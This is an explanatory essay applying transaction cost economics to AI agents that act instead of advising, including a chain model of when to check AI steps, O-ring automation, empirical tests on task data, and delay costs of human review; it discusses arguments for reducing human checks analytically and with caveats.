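# Transaction costs and the shift from AI that advises to AI that acts

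## What it means for an AI to advise or to act, and how economists explain who does a task

Transaction cost economics studies what it costs to arrange an exchange, as distinct from what it costs to do the work. Arranging an exchange involves finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms, monitoring the other side and enforcing the agreement. Economists developed the subject to explain why firms do some tasks themselves and pay outsiders for others. They have begun to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now take actions for people as well as informing them. An *advisory AI* returns information or a recommendation and leaves the action to a person. An *AI agent* takes actions itself, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In *end-to-end agency*, an AI carries a task from instruction to finished result and no person acts in between.

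The yearly renewal of a car insurance policy, for example, has five steps: gather quotes, compare them, choose one, sign and pay. (A *step* here is the smallest unit of work that someone can give to a person or to an AI.) An advisory AI can gather the quotes, compare them and name the one it ranks highest. The policyholder then reads the recommendation, decides whether to trust it, opens the insurer's website, types in the details again, signs and pays. An AI agent also fills in the form, accepts the terms and makes the payment.

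Each time work passes between the person and the AI, there is a *handoff*, which takes time because one side has to explain and the other has to check. The agent removes the handoff in the middle of the task but leaves the one at the start, when the policyholder says what she wants, and perhaps one at the end, when she looks over what she has bought.

### Displaying the best action or executing it

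The standard statement of the difference comes from a dispute about AI safety. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of very advanced AI, for neglecting the distinction between a "tool" and an "agent". Both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays the result and the alternatives in a form that a person can use, while an agent executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes and shows the best one, but lets the user change the settings, follow the route or ignore it.

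On this account, a tool and an agent perform the same calculation and differ only in the instruction that follows it. Programmers can therefore choose to build a tool wherever they can separate the calculation from the instruction. Karnofsky believed they could do so with nearly all the software of his day, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute, disagreed. According to a later post, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he answered that tool AI is not trivial to build and is not obviously how developers should or will build advanced systems.

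Even in the insurance example, the two instructions don't fully separate advising from acting. To gather quotes, an AI may have to send the policyholder's address and driving record to a stranger's computer, which is already an action. Karnofsky answered a similar objection by saying that a tool could start with a fixed set of data and a few safe ways of collecting more, and that people could later stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved to work as intended. His answer makes the difference between advising and acting one of degree. A person may review some of the AI's steps (*checked steps*) and let the output of others go straight into the next step (*unchecked steps*), and the mix can change over time.

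Engineers graded automation in this way long before there were AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry also has its own levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies their scale to the renewal.

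| User's role | Division of work | The insurance renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user directs every action | The policyholder tells the AI which form to fill in, and when |
| Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together, and either can take over | She enters her driving history while the AI collects quotes |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences | The AI runs the renewal and asks how large an excess she would accept |
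| Approver | The agent turns to the user only for failures, high risks or required consent | The AI asks only before it signs |
| Observer | The agent does everything; the user can watch and switch it off | The AI renews every year and keeps a log |

A purely advisory AI sits below this scale, since even the "operator" commands a system that acts. The role names can also mislead, because other scales use them differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, includes a scale by Morris and colleagues in which the "consultant" is the AI rather than the person, and takes part only when a person invokes it. The same survey notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so much of what follows concerns the middle of the range, where a person still approves something. That approval may mean little, and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless approvals" among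 the design problems for the approver level.

### Coase's question

Economists have a theory about who does a task, such as signing or paying, though they developed it for factories. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) began from the textbook view that prices coordinate production. When the price of something rises in one place, resources move there. Inside a firm, however, a workman moves from one department to another because his employer orders him to. Coase asked why any organization exists if prices can do all the coordinating.

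Coase's answer was that using the price system has a cost. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices, and Coase thought that specialists who sell this information would reduce the cost without eliminating it. The buyer also has to negotiate a separate contract for every exchange. When he needs a service over a long period, he cannot say in advance exactly what he will want, so he prefers a contract that sets limits on what the supplier must do and lets him settle the details later. Employment is a contract of this sort. The worker agrees, for a wage, to obey directions within certain limits, and this one agreement replaces a long series of contracts.

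Coase argues that as a firm takes on more transactions, the cost of organizing each additional one tends to rise and the manager puts resources to the wrong use more often. The firm stops growing when organizing one more transaction itself would cost as much as carrying it out on the market or organizing it in another firm.

Frank Knight, another economist, had argued that firms exist because of uncertainty, with people who are confident in their own judgment taking charge and guaranteeing the rest a wage. Late in the paper, Coase objected that people with better judgment need not take charge, because they can sell advice. "Every business buys the services of a host of advisers," he wrote. Better judgment alone therefore doesn't explain why an adviser should also carry out the advice. If an AI picks better insurance than its user does, the user has a reason to consult it, but letting it sign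 and pay requires a different reason, such as avoiding the transaction costs of handing the task back to the user.

Coase also wrote in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, and that their effect on the size of firms depends on which cost falls further. He allowed that the telephone might make firms smaller. AI looks like such an invention, since it can help a person do her own renewal faster and can also do it for her. Better AI alone therefore does not determine whether people will do such tasks themselves or have AI do them.

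### Which transactions are costly

A weakness of Coase's account is that it did not fully specify which exchanges cost a lot to arrange. The economist Stanley Fischer complained that one could rationalize almost anything by invoking suitable transaction costs. Williamson (1979) quoted this complaint in *Transaction-Cost Economics* and tried to answer it by naming features of a transaction that an observer can look for beforehand.

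Williamson made two assumptions about people. The first is *bounded rationality*, meaning that people intend to act rationally but can foresee and process only so much, so any complicated contract has gaps. The second is *opportunism*, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile" and which includes making false or misleading statements. Only some people need to be opportunistic, as long as it is hard to tell beforehand who they are. The trouble comes from the two together, because people with unlimited foresight would write a contract that left nothing to exploit, and people who were not opportunistic could cover every gap with a single clause promising to behave responsibly.

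The unit of analysis is the transaction. In a 1981 article quoted in AcaWiki's *The economics of organization*, Williamson defined a transaction as occurring when a good or service passes "across a technologically separable interface". The point between a finished recommendation and carrying it out is such an interface. Karnofsky relied on the same separability when he said that programmers could stop after the calculation.

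Transactions differ in three attributes. *Frequency* is how often they recur. *Uncertainty* is how likely circumstances are to change in ways the contract did not foresee. *Asset specificity* is how much value an investment loses outside one particular relationship. Williamson thought specificity was probably the most important of the three and the least understood. Suppose a supplier builds equipment that only one customer can use. Many suppliers could have bid before the contract, but afterwards neither side can leave without a loss, and each can press the other for better terms whenever something needs changing. Economists call this pressure *hold-up*. The investment can also be skills that people learn on the job or the private language that two parties develop over years of dealing with each other, and Williamson gave these as much attention as equipment.

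Williamson started from the premise that buying normally beats making. An outside supplier serves many customers, so it can work at a larger scale and pool demands that rise and fall at different times. Transaction costs must be substantial to outweigh these advantages. They are not substantial for standard goods, because an unhappy buyer can go elsewhere, so the market works well however often people trade and however uncertain the future is. Occasional purchases of something specialized call for a contract and an outside party who can settle disputes, as an architect does on a building project. When two firms deal repeatedly and the investments are partly specialized, they tend to build a long-term relationship with its own ways of adjusting terms. If those investments are highly specialized, Williamson expected one firm to own both stages of production, an arrangement called *vertical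 integration*.

Common ownership settles disputes neatly, but a single firm could not own everything, leave each part to run as before and step in only where that helped. Williamson (2009) explained why in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*. The owner would have to promise to intervene only when intervention brought a net gain, and the managers of the acquired part would have to promise to take due care of assets they no longer owned. Nobody can enforce either promise, because the owner controls the accounts and carelessness comes to light late. Williamson also insisted that a large transaction cost does not explain a choice between alternatives unless it differs between them. A policyholder's difficulty in reading insurance documents is a transaction cost, but it favours an AI agent only to the extent that the agent lowers it by more than an advisory AI would.

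### Who decides what the contract left out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out a gap in Williamson's account. It doesn't explain why a supplier who behaves opportunistically as an independent firm would stop when the customer buys the firm and he becomes an employee, since he is just as self-interested as before. Their answer was that the purchase changes who has control. A contract can list *specific rights*, but it can never list everything. Whoever owns an asset holds the *residual rights*, which are all the rights over it that the contract doesn't list. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a fixed number of copies, and the book then sells unexpectedly well. The contract doesn't mention a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

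Grossman and Hart turned this into a model with two dates. At the first date each of two managers makes an investment, such as effort in setting up a good firm, that no court could verify. At the second date the owners take decisions that the contract could not specify, and the managers can renegotiate those decisions and split the gain equally. Write B′(a, x) for a manager's marginal net benefit from investing an amount a when the later decisions suit him to degree x. Let e be the value of x under the jointly efficient decisions and d its value if the talks fail. The manager invests up to the point where

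½ B′(a, d) + ½ B′(a, e) = 0

whereas efficient investment would require B′(a, e) = 0. Half of his attention, so to speak, goes to his fallback position. Ownership improves the owner's fallback and worsens the other manager's. If marginal benefits are high where total benefits are high, as Grossman and Hart assumed, the owner invests too much and the other manager too little. With separate ownership both are likely to invest moderately. A merger thus moves the distortion from one place to another, and it pays when one side's investment matters much more than the other's.

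Grossman and Hart tested the idea on insurance renewals. Some American insurers own the list of policyholders that their human sales agents serve. Others sell through independent agents who own their lists and can move a client to a rival company when the policy runs out. A careful agent spends effort now, on choosing the right policy and handling claims well, and earns the reward later, when the client renews. If the insurer owned the list, it could raise its prices or let its service slip, the clients would leave, and the agent would lose the reward. So agents should own the list where renewal depends heavily on their work. The figures that Grossman and Hart collected, from the 1970s and 1980s, fit this. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65 percent of premiums in property and casualty insurance, where policies are short, and about 12 percent in life insurance, where they are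 long. This is a correlation within one industry, and another economist, Howard Marvel, had explained part of the pattern by whether the insurer or the agent does the advertising. The case is still useful because an AI that handles renewals will gather something like a client list, with a record of the user's cover, claims and preferences, and it matters who controls that record at the next renewal.

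At the end of the paper, Grossman and Hart extended their argument from assets to actions. An employer holds most of the residual rights over what an employee does, while an independent contractor keeps most of them. Instructions to an AI agent, like contracts, leave some decisions open. "Renew my car insurance at a good price" doesn't specify the excess, the optional extras or whether to pay monthly. If the AI only advises, the policyholder makes these choices herself when she signs, but an agent makes them for her, in ways that depend partly on how its supplier built it.

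### The same step from the user's side and from the supplier's

A user deciding whether to hand over a step therefore faces a *make-or-buy decision*, the choice between doing a task oneself and having an outside party do it. If she signs and pays herself, that is "make"; if she rents an AI agent to do it, that is "buy". Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply the theory in much this way in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They separate a direct approach, in which agents perform market tasks for people, from an advisory one, in which agents help people decide, and they expect both to lower transaction costs. Insurance shopping is among the markets where they expect agents to be adopted early, because buyers there know less than sellers and already use brokers and comparison sites. They also stress that nobody wants an agent for its own sake. People will use one if it decides better than they would,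 or if it decides about as well or even somewhat worse but with far less cost and effort.

Williamson's attributes apply fairly easily to the renewal. It recurs once a year, and it is uncertain because prices, cover and the policyholder's circumstances can change. Its asset specificity is low as long as any AI can read the old policy and start afresh, but rises if one supplier's system has learned her preferences over several years and she cannot transfer that knowledge to another supplier.

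The theory fits AI agents less well in two respects. First, renting an agent is a purchase, but the user continues to direct the agent afterward, giving general instructions and filling in the details later, which is how Coase described employment. He conceded that there is no sharp line between a firm and a contract, only differences in the degree of direction. Second, the theory attributes opportunism to people. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that developers could in principle design AI agents with no desire to shirk. But they also compare the instructions and rewards that people give an AI to an incomplete contract, and conclude that one cannot be sure what an AI agent is optimizing. Williamson's assumption of opportunism still applies unchanged to the company that supplies the agent, since it has its own interests.

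A supplier that adds execution to advice is engaging in *forward integration*, a move toward the customer. A comparison site does this when it starts to sign and pay on its visitors' behalf. (Shahidi and colleagues use "vertical integration" mostly for a move in the opposite direction, in which a company that sells agents builds its own underlying AI model.) In the textbook case, another firm did the new stage before, but here the customer often did it herself, unpaid.

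The user is outsourcing a stage and the supplier is integrating one, but these are changes at different boundaries. Specific investment between user and supplier makes it riskier for her to hand the step over, since she may become locked in. Specific investment between the advice and its execution favours using one supplier for both, because whoever compared the quotes already has the details needed to buy. She could also take advice from one company and have another carry it out, as people do when they consult a comparison site and then ring a broker.

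### Two readings of the theory

People draw opposite conclusions from this body of work. One is that demand for AI agents is unavoidable. Every task that returns to a person before it is finished carries the cost of a handoff, and that cost becomes a larger share of the total as the AI's own work gets cheaper. Users and firms that eliminate these handoffs will do better than those that keep them. Law or the fear of rare disasters may delay them, but Gwern writes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the pressure "will always be there".

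The other reading starts from the same comparison of costs but focuses on those that governments set. A *friction* is any cost, delay or requirement that makes handing a step to an AI less attractive, and some frictions are rules. Coase gave the early example of a sales tax, which falls on a transaction between two firms but not on the same transaction inside one firm. Such a tax would encourage firms to form or grow even if nothing else did. By the same logic, a rule that an insurer may accept only a policyholder's own signature would keep the signing with a person, however good the AI. On this view, the theory can be used to list the places where a regulator could stop AI from moving from advice to action.

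Coase doubted that taxes and quotas had brought firms into existence, though he thought they would have done so if nothing else had. Williamson argued in his Nobel lecture that anyone who wants to replace an existing arrangement must describe a feasible alternative and show that it would bring a net gain after the costs of putting it into effect. For the signature rule, those costs would include the time of every policyholder who has to sign, and the money that insurers and the regulator spend making sure that the policyholder, not her software, signed.

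## Comparing the cost of doing the next step oneself with the cost of handing it to an AI

A policyholder spends time whether she signs for herself or hands the signing to an AI, and judging a particular case starts with comparing the two amounts. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues make this comparison for a firm whose product requires a fixed sequence of steps. They count only the time of the people involved, so the best arrangement is the one that takes the least of it.

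### Three ways to get a step done

A person can do the step by hand in time tM, or ask an AI to do it and check the output. Each attempt with the AI takes time tA, which covers writing the request and inspecting the output, and succeeds with probability q. If she retries until an attempt succeeds, she needs 1/q attempts on average, so a checked step takes her tA/q on average. If each attempt takes 4 minutes and the AI succeeds nine times in ten, she should expect to spend about 4.4 minutes.

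The third way is an unchecked step, which in this model exists only inside a run of consecutive AI steps. The AI works through the whole run and the person checks only the last output. This is an AI chain. One failure anywhere in the run spoils the result, and Demirer and colleagues assume that failures at different steps are independent, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances of its steps. The expected cost of a chain of n steps is therefore

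tA of the last step ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She might do the first and last steps herself, have an AI do the three in the middle, and read only the report. If the AI did all five steps in a single chain, with a check on the finished result, that would be end-to-end agency.

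Handing an AI a chain of steps saves time because the person checks only the last step. Longer chains also waste some time, because each added step makes an attempt more likely to fail, and the person has to repeat that check after a failure.

### Why a step that the person does better can still go to the AI

Demirer and colleagues work through an example with three steps. Their numbers have no units, but minutes will do.

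| Step | By hand (tM) | Check per attempt (tA) | Chance of success (q) | As a checked step (tA/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, it makes sense for the person to do the first two and the AI to do only the third. The AI is very reliable on the first step, but checking its work takes as long as doing the step oneself. It usually fails on the second step. Three other arrangements are also worth comparing.

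| Arrangement | Calculation | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Each step to whoever is cheaper on it | 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 | 35.4 |
| First step by hand, then a chain of the second and third | 25 + 4/(0.3 × 0.9) | 39.8 |
| A chain of the first and second, then the third as a checked step | 3.5/(0.95 × 0.3) + 4/0.9 | 16.7 |
| One chain of all three | 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) | 15.6 |

The full chain takes less than half the time of the step-by-step assignment, even though it fails about three times in four and the person has to check almost four attempts. Compared with using the AI for the third step alone, adding the other two steps adds 11.2 minutes of checking. The unreliable second step accounts for 10.4 of those minutes, and she could have done it herself in 6, so giving it to the AI loses 4.4 minutes. But the first step adds only 0.8 minutes and would have taken her 25. If she did the second step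 by hand, she would lose that saving, because she would have to check the first step separately or do it herself. It is therefore worth giving the AI the second step, which it does badly, because that step connects one that is slow to check with one that is quick to check.

The paper's first proposition generalizes this. A person may do a step more cheaply than an AI when each works on it alone, but however large her advantage, the cheapest arrangement gives the step to the AI for some values of the neighbouring steps. The second half of the proposition is that if the AI already does the step in the cheapest arrangement, making it more reliable on that step or on either neighbour never returns the step to the person. Both halves compare only ways of arranging a step and its two neighbours while the rest of the task stays the same, so they don't establish the best arrangement of a long task.

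The usual mistake is to ask of each step separately whether the AI does it better than the person. In the example, the work then takes 35.4 minutes when it could take 15.6. The mistake is easy to make because most published measures of what AI can do are lists of such comparisons.

Avoiding it takes only a little more arithmetic. Let C(k) be the least time in which a person can finish the first k steps. If the last of those steps is done by hand, the total is C(k−1) plus that step's tM. If it ends a chain, the total is the chain's time plus the C of everything before the chain. In the example, C(1) is 25. C(2) is 12.3, from chaining the first two steps, which beats 31 by hand. C(3) is the smallest of 12.3 + 8, 12.3 + 4.4, 25 + 14.8 and the full chain's 15.6. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of steps, but Demirer and colleagues prove that the number of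 calculations this method needs grows only with the square of the number of steps. A spreadsheet can handle the calculations for most real tasks, but getting accurate values for q is harder.

### The order of the steps

Since only neighbouring steps can share a check, the same steps can suit AI well in one order and badly in another. The paper's second example has two easy steps, each with tM = 8, tA = 6 and q = 0.7, and two hard steps, each with tM = 6, tA = 3.5 and q = 0.3, the same values as the second step above. None of the four is worth giving to the AI separately, because an easy step would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with the AI and 8 by hand, and a hard step would take 3.5/0.3 = 11.7 minutes with the AI and 6 by hand.

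If easy and hard steps alternate, chaining doesn't help either. Chaining an easy step with the hard one after it takes 3.5/(0.7 × 0.3) = 16.7 minutes, compared with 14 by hand, so the person does everything herself in 28 minutes. If the AI and the steps stay the same but the two easy steps come first, chaining the easy pair takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes, compared with 16 by hand. Half the steps then go to the AI, and the total falls to 24.2 minutes.

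In Burnham's article *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Peyman Shahidi, one of the paper's authors, contrasts lecturing with tutoring. The two involve similar activities, but a lecturer prepares material in advance, so an AI can do several steps of the preparation in a row. A tutor goes back and forth with a student, and each reply from the student interrupts any sequence of steps the AI has started.

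Demirer and colleagues also built a *fragmentation index* to measure how scattered the suitable steps are. They imagine a prophet who knows in advance which steps the AI would get right at the first attempt. The prophet chains each unbroken run of successes and deals with every other step separately, and the index is the expected cost of doing so. If every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least one unit by hand, the only part of the index that depends on the order of the steps is

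− (q₁q₂ + q₂q₃ + … + qₘ₋₁qₘ)

so the index is lowest when reliable steps sit next to each other. Under the same conditions it always lies between a quarter of the true minimum cost and five quarters of it. These bounds are wide, and the index is better for comparing workflows than for pricing one.

A rule of thumb from the proof of those bounds is to extend a chain as long as its chance of success stays at or above one half. The rule is rough, particularly when checking times differ a lot between steps. In the three-step example, it would miss the whole saving by ending the chain after the first step, because adding the second would lower the chance of success to 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29.

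### Why better AI may change little and then a great deal

To study progress in AI, Demirer and colleagues give the AI a general quality α between 0 and 1 and each step a difficulty d, and set the AI's success rate on a step to q = α^d. They then return to the first example, giving the hard second step a difficulty of 11 and the easy third step a difficulty of 1. At α = 0.9, these difficulties give roughly the success rates used before.

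Below α = 0.5, the person does both steps herself in 14 minutes, and improvements in the AI make no difference to her. From 0.5 to about 0.92, she uses the AI only for the easy step, and her total time is 6 + 4/α minutes. Above 0.92, it is faster to have the AI chain the two steps, which takes her 4/α¹² minutes. Her total time falls by 3.7 minutes, from 14 to 10.3, as α rises from 0.5 to 0.92, and by another 6.3 minutes, to 4, as α rises from 0.92 to 1, a perfect AI.

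Her time doesn't drop suddenly at the threshold, because the old arrangement and the new one take equally long there. But the division of work changes abruptly, and the time saved per unit of α jumps from 4.7 just below 0.92 to 134 just above it. A user who tried an AI agent shortly before such a point and found it hardly worth having could not have told from her own experience how soon that would change.

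Shahidi told Burnham that the costs of adopting AI exceed the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. That doesn't follow from the formulas, in which AI is free to run and a firm that gains nothing from it doesn't use it. It may still be true of real firms, which pay for software, training and reorganization before they see any benefit.

The abruptness of the change also depends on assuming that steps are indivisible. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) models jobs whose boundaries can move by small amounts, and finds that smooth technical progress mostly changes the content of jobs smoothly. Jobs reorganize suddenly when their number changes or where standardized interfaces fix the points at which work can pass from one job to another. Different tasks also have different thresholds, so AI use across an economy could rise quite steadily even if every workflow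 changed abruptly.

### When the work also passes between colleagues

So far one person has done all the human work. In a firm, work also passes between employees, and Demirer and colleagues describe the cost of this as the counterpart, inside a firm, of the transaction costs that Coase and Williamson studied. They price a job by multiplying skill by time:

cost of a job = (sum of the skills its tasks require) × (time for its tasks + time to hand the work on)

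The multiplication matters because an employer pays for all of a worker's skills during every minute of the job. A professor who wipes the board earns a professor's wage while doing it. The university could hire someone cheaper to wipe it, but the lecture would stop while the professor found that person and explained what to do.

In their example, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. If handing work on took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 9. But if the first worker needs 3 units of time to pass the work on and the second needs 0.5, three specialists cost 18.5. Giving the first two tasks to one person would then cost slightly less, at 18, while giving all three to one worker would cost 30.

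AI can make it cheaper both to combine jobs and to split them. When AI does several steps in a row, the person in charge needs only the skill to check the last one, which favours combining jobs. AI also makes each handoff cheaper, which favours splitting them, because the worker who spends time on it earns less and an AI can write the summary that goes with the work. Demirer and colleagues decline to predict which effect is larger. Gans adds that AI could change how work is divided into jobs without automating any of it, by reducing how much context is lost in handoffs. A firm can therefore gain from AI that only helps colleagues brief each other, and should work out what that would cost before paying for an agent that does the work.

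### The comparison with O-ring production

The chain formula multiplies success chances, as Kremer (1993) did in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The paper models production in which a mistake in any one of several tasks can ruin the result, so output rises steeply with skill. The title refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, applied the idea to machines. The qualities of all the tasks in a job multiply, and a worker divides a fixed number of hours among the tasks she still does. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* goes through the algebra. Suppose that she has h hours and n tasks, and that a task's quality is the time she spends on it multiplied by her productivity a. Output is then (ah/n)ⁿ. If a machine takes over k of the tasks at quality θ, she spreads her hours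 over the other n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When a worker has five tasks, automating one of them is an improvement as long as the machine's quality on that task is more than about 41 percent of what hers was. The threshold is this low because she now does the other four tasks better. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes a lawyer who no longer spends hours on routine documents and has more time to understand what the client wants.

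Under both models, it is a mistake to compare costs one step at a time, and several steps can become worth automating at once even though the machine improves gradually. The models differ in how they treat mistakes and saved time. In the chain model, the person tries again after a failure until the product is right, and the time she saves overall is not put back into the work. In the O-ring model, the machine's lower quality remains in the finished product, and she spends the time she saves on the steps she still does. The chain formula therefore fits tasks that are either right or wrong, such as filling in an insurer's form. The O-ring model fits tasks where more attention keeps improving the result, and in those tasks the steps a person keeps become more valuable as the AI takes over the rest.

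The essay also describes an opposing incentive. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker who does it has nineteen other tasks, the firm will still need her, but if it is her last task, the firm saves her whole wage. So firms should be keenest to automate when very little human work remains, which is also when each remaining human step may contribute most.

### Tests on occupations and business processes

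Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions: the steps done by AI should occur in consecutive runs, a step should be more likely to go to AI if its neighbours do, and people should use AI less when the steps it can do are scattered. For each step, they needed to know whether AI could do it, whether people use AI for it, and where it falls in the sequence.

Their larger dataset is O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters in an earlier study had judged which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. To measure actual use, the researchers used data Anthropic published in 2025 on conversations with its chatbot Claude. They counted a task as done with AI if Anthropic had reported how people were using Claude in at least some of the conversations about it. Anthropic gave no such information for nearly a third of the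 tasks in the data, either because it could not classify the conversations or to protect privacy, and the researchers counted those tasks as done by hand. By this count, about 13 percent of all tasks were done with AI, which probably understates actual use. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

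The second dataset avoids that problem. A business association, the American Productivity & Quality Center, publishes descriptions of processes such as procurement, with the steps in the order practitioners reported. The descriptions gave 13,482 steps in 525 groups but no information about AI, so the researchers matched each step to the O\*NET task with the most similar wording and copied its labels. Only 15 percent of steps had a close enough match. The researchers counted the rest as done by hand, which left 4 percent as done with AI.

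| Prediction | Occupations (order from a language model) | Business processes (order from practitioners) |
|---|---|---|
| AI work comes in runs | Average run of 1.45 tasks, longer than in random orderings | Average run of 1.16 steps, against 1.09 in random orderings |
| AI neighbours make AI use likelier | By 11 percentage points; by 4 to 6 when comparing within similar occupations or activities | Too few cases to test |
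| Scattered steps get less AI | No detectable effect | 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use for each standard deviation of scatter |

The neighbour effect is fairly large compared with an average of 13 percent, and it nearly disappears two positions away, as it should if runs are short. The third result has changed. In a June 2026 summary, Demirer and colleagues still reported that scattered steps lower AI use "at the job level", but in the October version of the paper they find a significant effect only for business processes, not for occupations. They argue that scatter is visible only where someone has recorded the order of the steps properly. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after one of the two datasets did not show the effect.

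The occupational results rely on the language model's ordering of steps, which is informative but contains many errors. When the researchers gave the model 345 documented processes with the steps shuffled, it put 70 percent of neighbouring pairs in the right order, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and recovered the entire order in 24 percent of the processes. On records of work that organizations had carried out, including traffic fines, hospital care and loan applications, it ordered 68 percent of neighbouring pairs correctly. Different prompts produced orders that agreed with one another more than they agreed with the practitioners.

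More seriously, neither dataset records whether anyone checked the AI's work between two steps. If an employee asks Claude for an analysis, reads it carefully, and then asks for a report, the data show two AI tasks in a row, but in the model these are two separately checked steps. Anthropic's data do separate conversations in which people delegate a task to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude. When Demirer and colleagues restricted the neighbour test to delegated tasks, the effects became smaller and often statistically insignificant, which they attribute to the small number of such tasks.

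The runs may also occur because neighbouring steps are often alike, so an AI that is good at one tends to be good at the next. The comparisons within types of activity remove part of this effect from the occupational results. For business processes, the matching by wording could add to the effect, since neighbouring steps with similar descriptions tend to receive the same label. The tests are therefore good evidence that AI use clusters within workflows, but weak evidence that saved checks are the reason. Demirer and colleagues present the results as associations rather than causal effects.

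### How much depends on the assumptions

None of these tests measures the assumptions behind the chain formula, but the three-step example gives an idea of how much each one matters.

Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently is fairly harmless. If failures tend to occur together, because a misread instruction ruins everything at once, then fewer attempts fail and the chain takes less time. At best, it would succeed as often as its weakest step, 30 percent of the time, and take 13.3 minutes. It would be worse if the AI did each step less well inside a chain than alone, for instance because nobody had tidied up its input. Even then, the chain's success rate could fall from 26 percent to about 11 percent before assigning the work step by step took less time.

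Independence between *attempts* matters much more. The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. But an AI may fail because it lacks a piece of information or cannot do that particular case at all, and then it will fail again. Suppose every failure is of this kind, so the person tries the chain once and does everything by hand if it fails. Her expected time is 4 + 0.74 × 39, or 33 minutes. Using the AI only for the third step, on the same terms, would take 35.8 minutes. The chain is still faster, but by 3 minutes instead of 20. So anyone estimating q also needs to know whether the AI succeeds when it retries cases it has failed.

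Retrying also requires that a failed attempt have no lasting effects. The person can throw away a draft report, but signing and paying often have lasting effects, and a failed attempt may leave her with a policy she didn't want.

Demirer and colleagues concede that a longer chain could take longer to check, but say that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than the added step would on its own. In the example, the person does any extra checking on nearly four attempts, so small additions matter. If each added step lengthened the check by more than about 16 seconds, it would be better to chain only the first two steps and check the third separately. The AI would still do the second step even if the addition were 5 minutes. The best chain length is therefore sensitive to checking time, but the case for handing over the second step is much less so. The model also sets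 the price of running the AI at zero, on the ground that firms pay a flat subscription. Where suppliers charge by use, the full chain loses some of its advantage, because it uses about twelve step-runs for each finished result, compared with about one for the step-by-step assignment.

The assumption that the final check catches every error is the most doubtful of all. Suppose instead that the check misses a share m of bad results, and write Q for the chain's chance of success. The share of accepted results that are wrong is then

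m(1 − Q) ÷ (Q + m(1 − Q))

If the person misses one bad result in ten, about 22 percent of what she accepts from the three-step chain is wrong. If she used the AI only for the third step and missed errors at the same rate, about 1 percent would be wrong. The share is higher for the chain because it fails more often, which gives her more bad results to miss. The chain formula leaves out the harm these errors cause, which depends on the task. Missing them would even reduce the time she spends, from 15.6 minutes to 12.1, because each bad result she accepts spares her another attempt. A user who tracked only her time would therefore count the missed errors as a saving.

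## What is lost when a person keeps the final decision

When a person keeps the final decision, the rest of the task has to wait for her. The chain model includes the minutes she works but omits this waiting time, on which Gwern bases much of his economic argument for AI agents.

### Delay

His starting point is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to account for most of the time. If a person's part takes a share p of the original time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

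1 ÷ (p + (1 − p)/s)

In a job of 100 minutes, let the person's part take 10.

| Speed of the AI | AI's part | Person's part | Total | Total if the AI also does her part, at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As at first | 90 min | 10 min | 100 min | 100 min |
| 10 times faster | 9 min | 10 min | 19 min | 10 min |
| 100 times faster | 0.9 min | 10 min | 10.9 min | 1 min |

Suppose a person does 10 minutes of a 100-minute job and an AI does the rest. However fast the AI becomes, the job still takes at least 10 minutes, so it can never be done more than ten times faster. If the AI starts out working at the person's speed, giving it her part saves no time at first. Once the AI is ten times faster, doing so would save nearly half the remaining time, and at a hundred times faster, more than nine tenths. Gwern concludes that as AI improves, it can be worth replacing the person even with an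 AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is faster or cheaper. His example is high-frequency trading, where a firm that kept a person responsible for half the delay in each decision could never trade more than twice as fast as it does now.

Amdahl's law can be used to calculate the size of the delay, but not how much it matters. A trading firm may lose the whole profit on a trade if it waits a fraction of a second, while a policyholder whose insurance runs out in three weeks loses nothing by deciding tomorrow. The delay can also be much longer than the time the person spends working. If the AI finishes at six in the evening and the person starts a ten-minute review at nine the next morning, the job has already been held up for fifteen hours. This matters most in firms where other jobs depend on that one.

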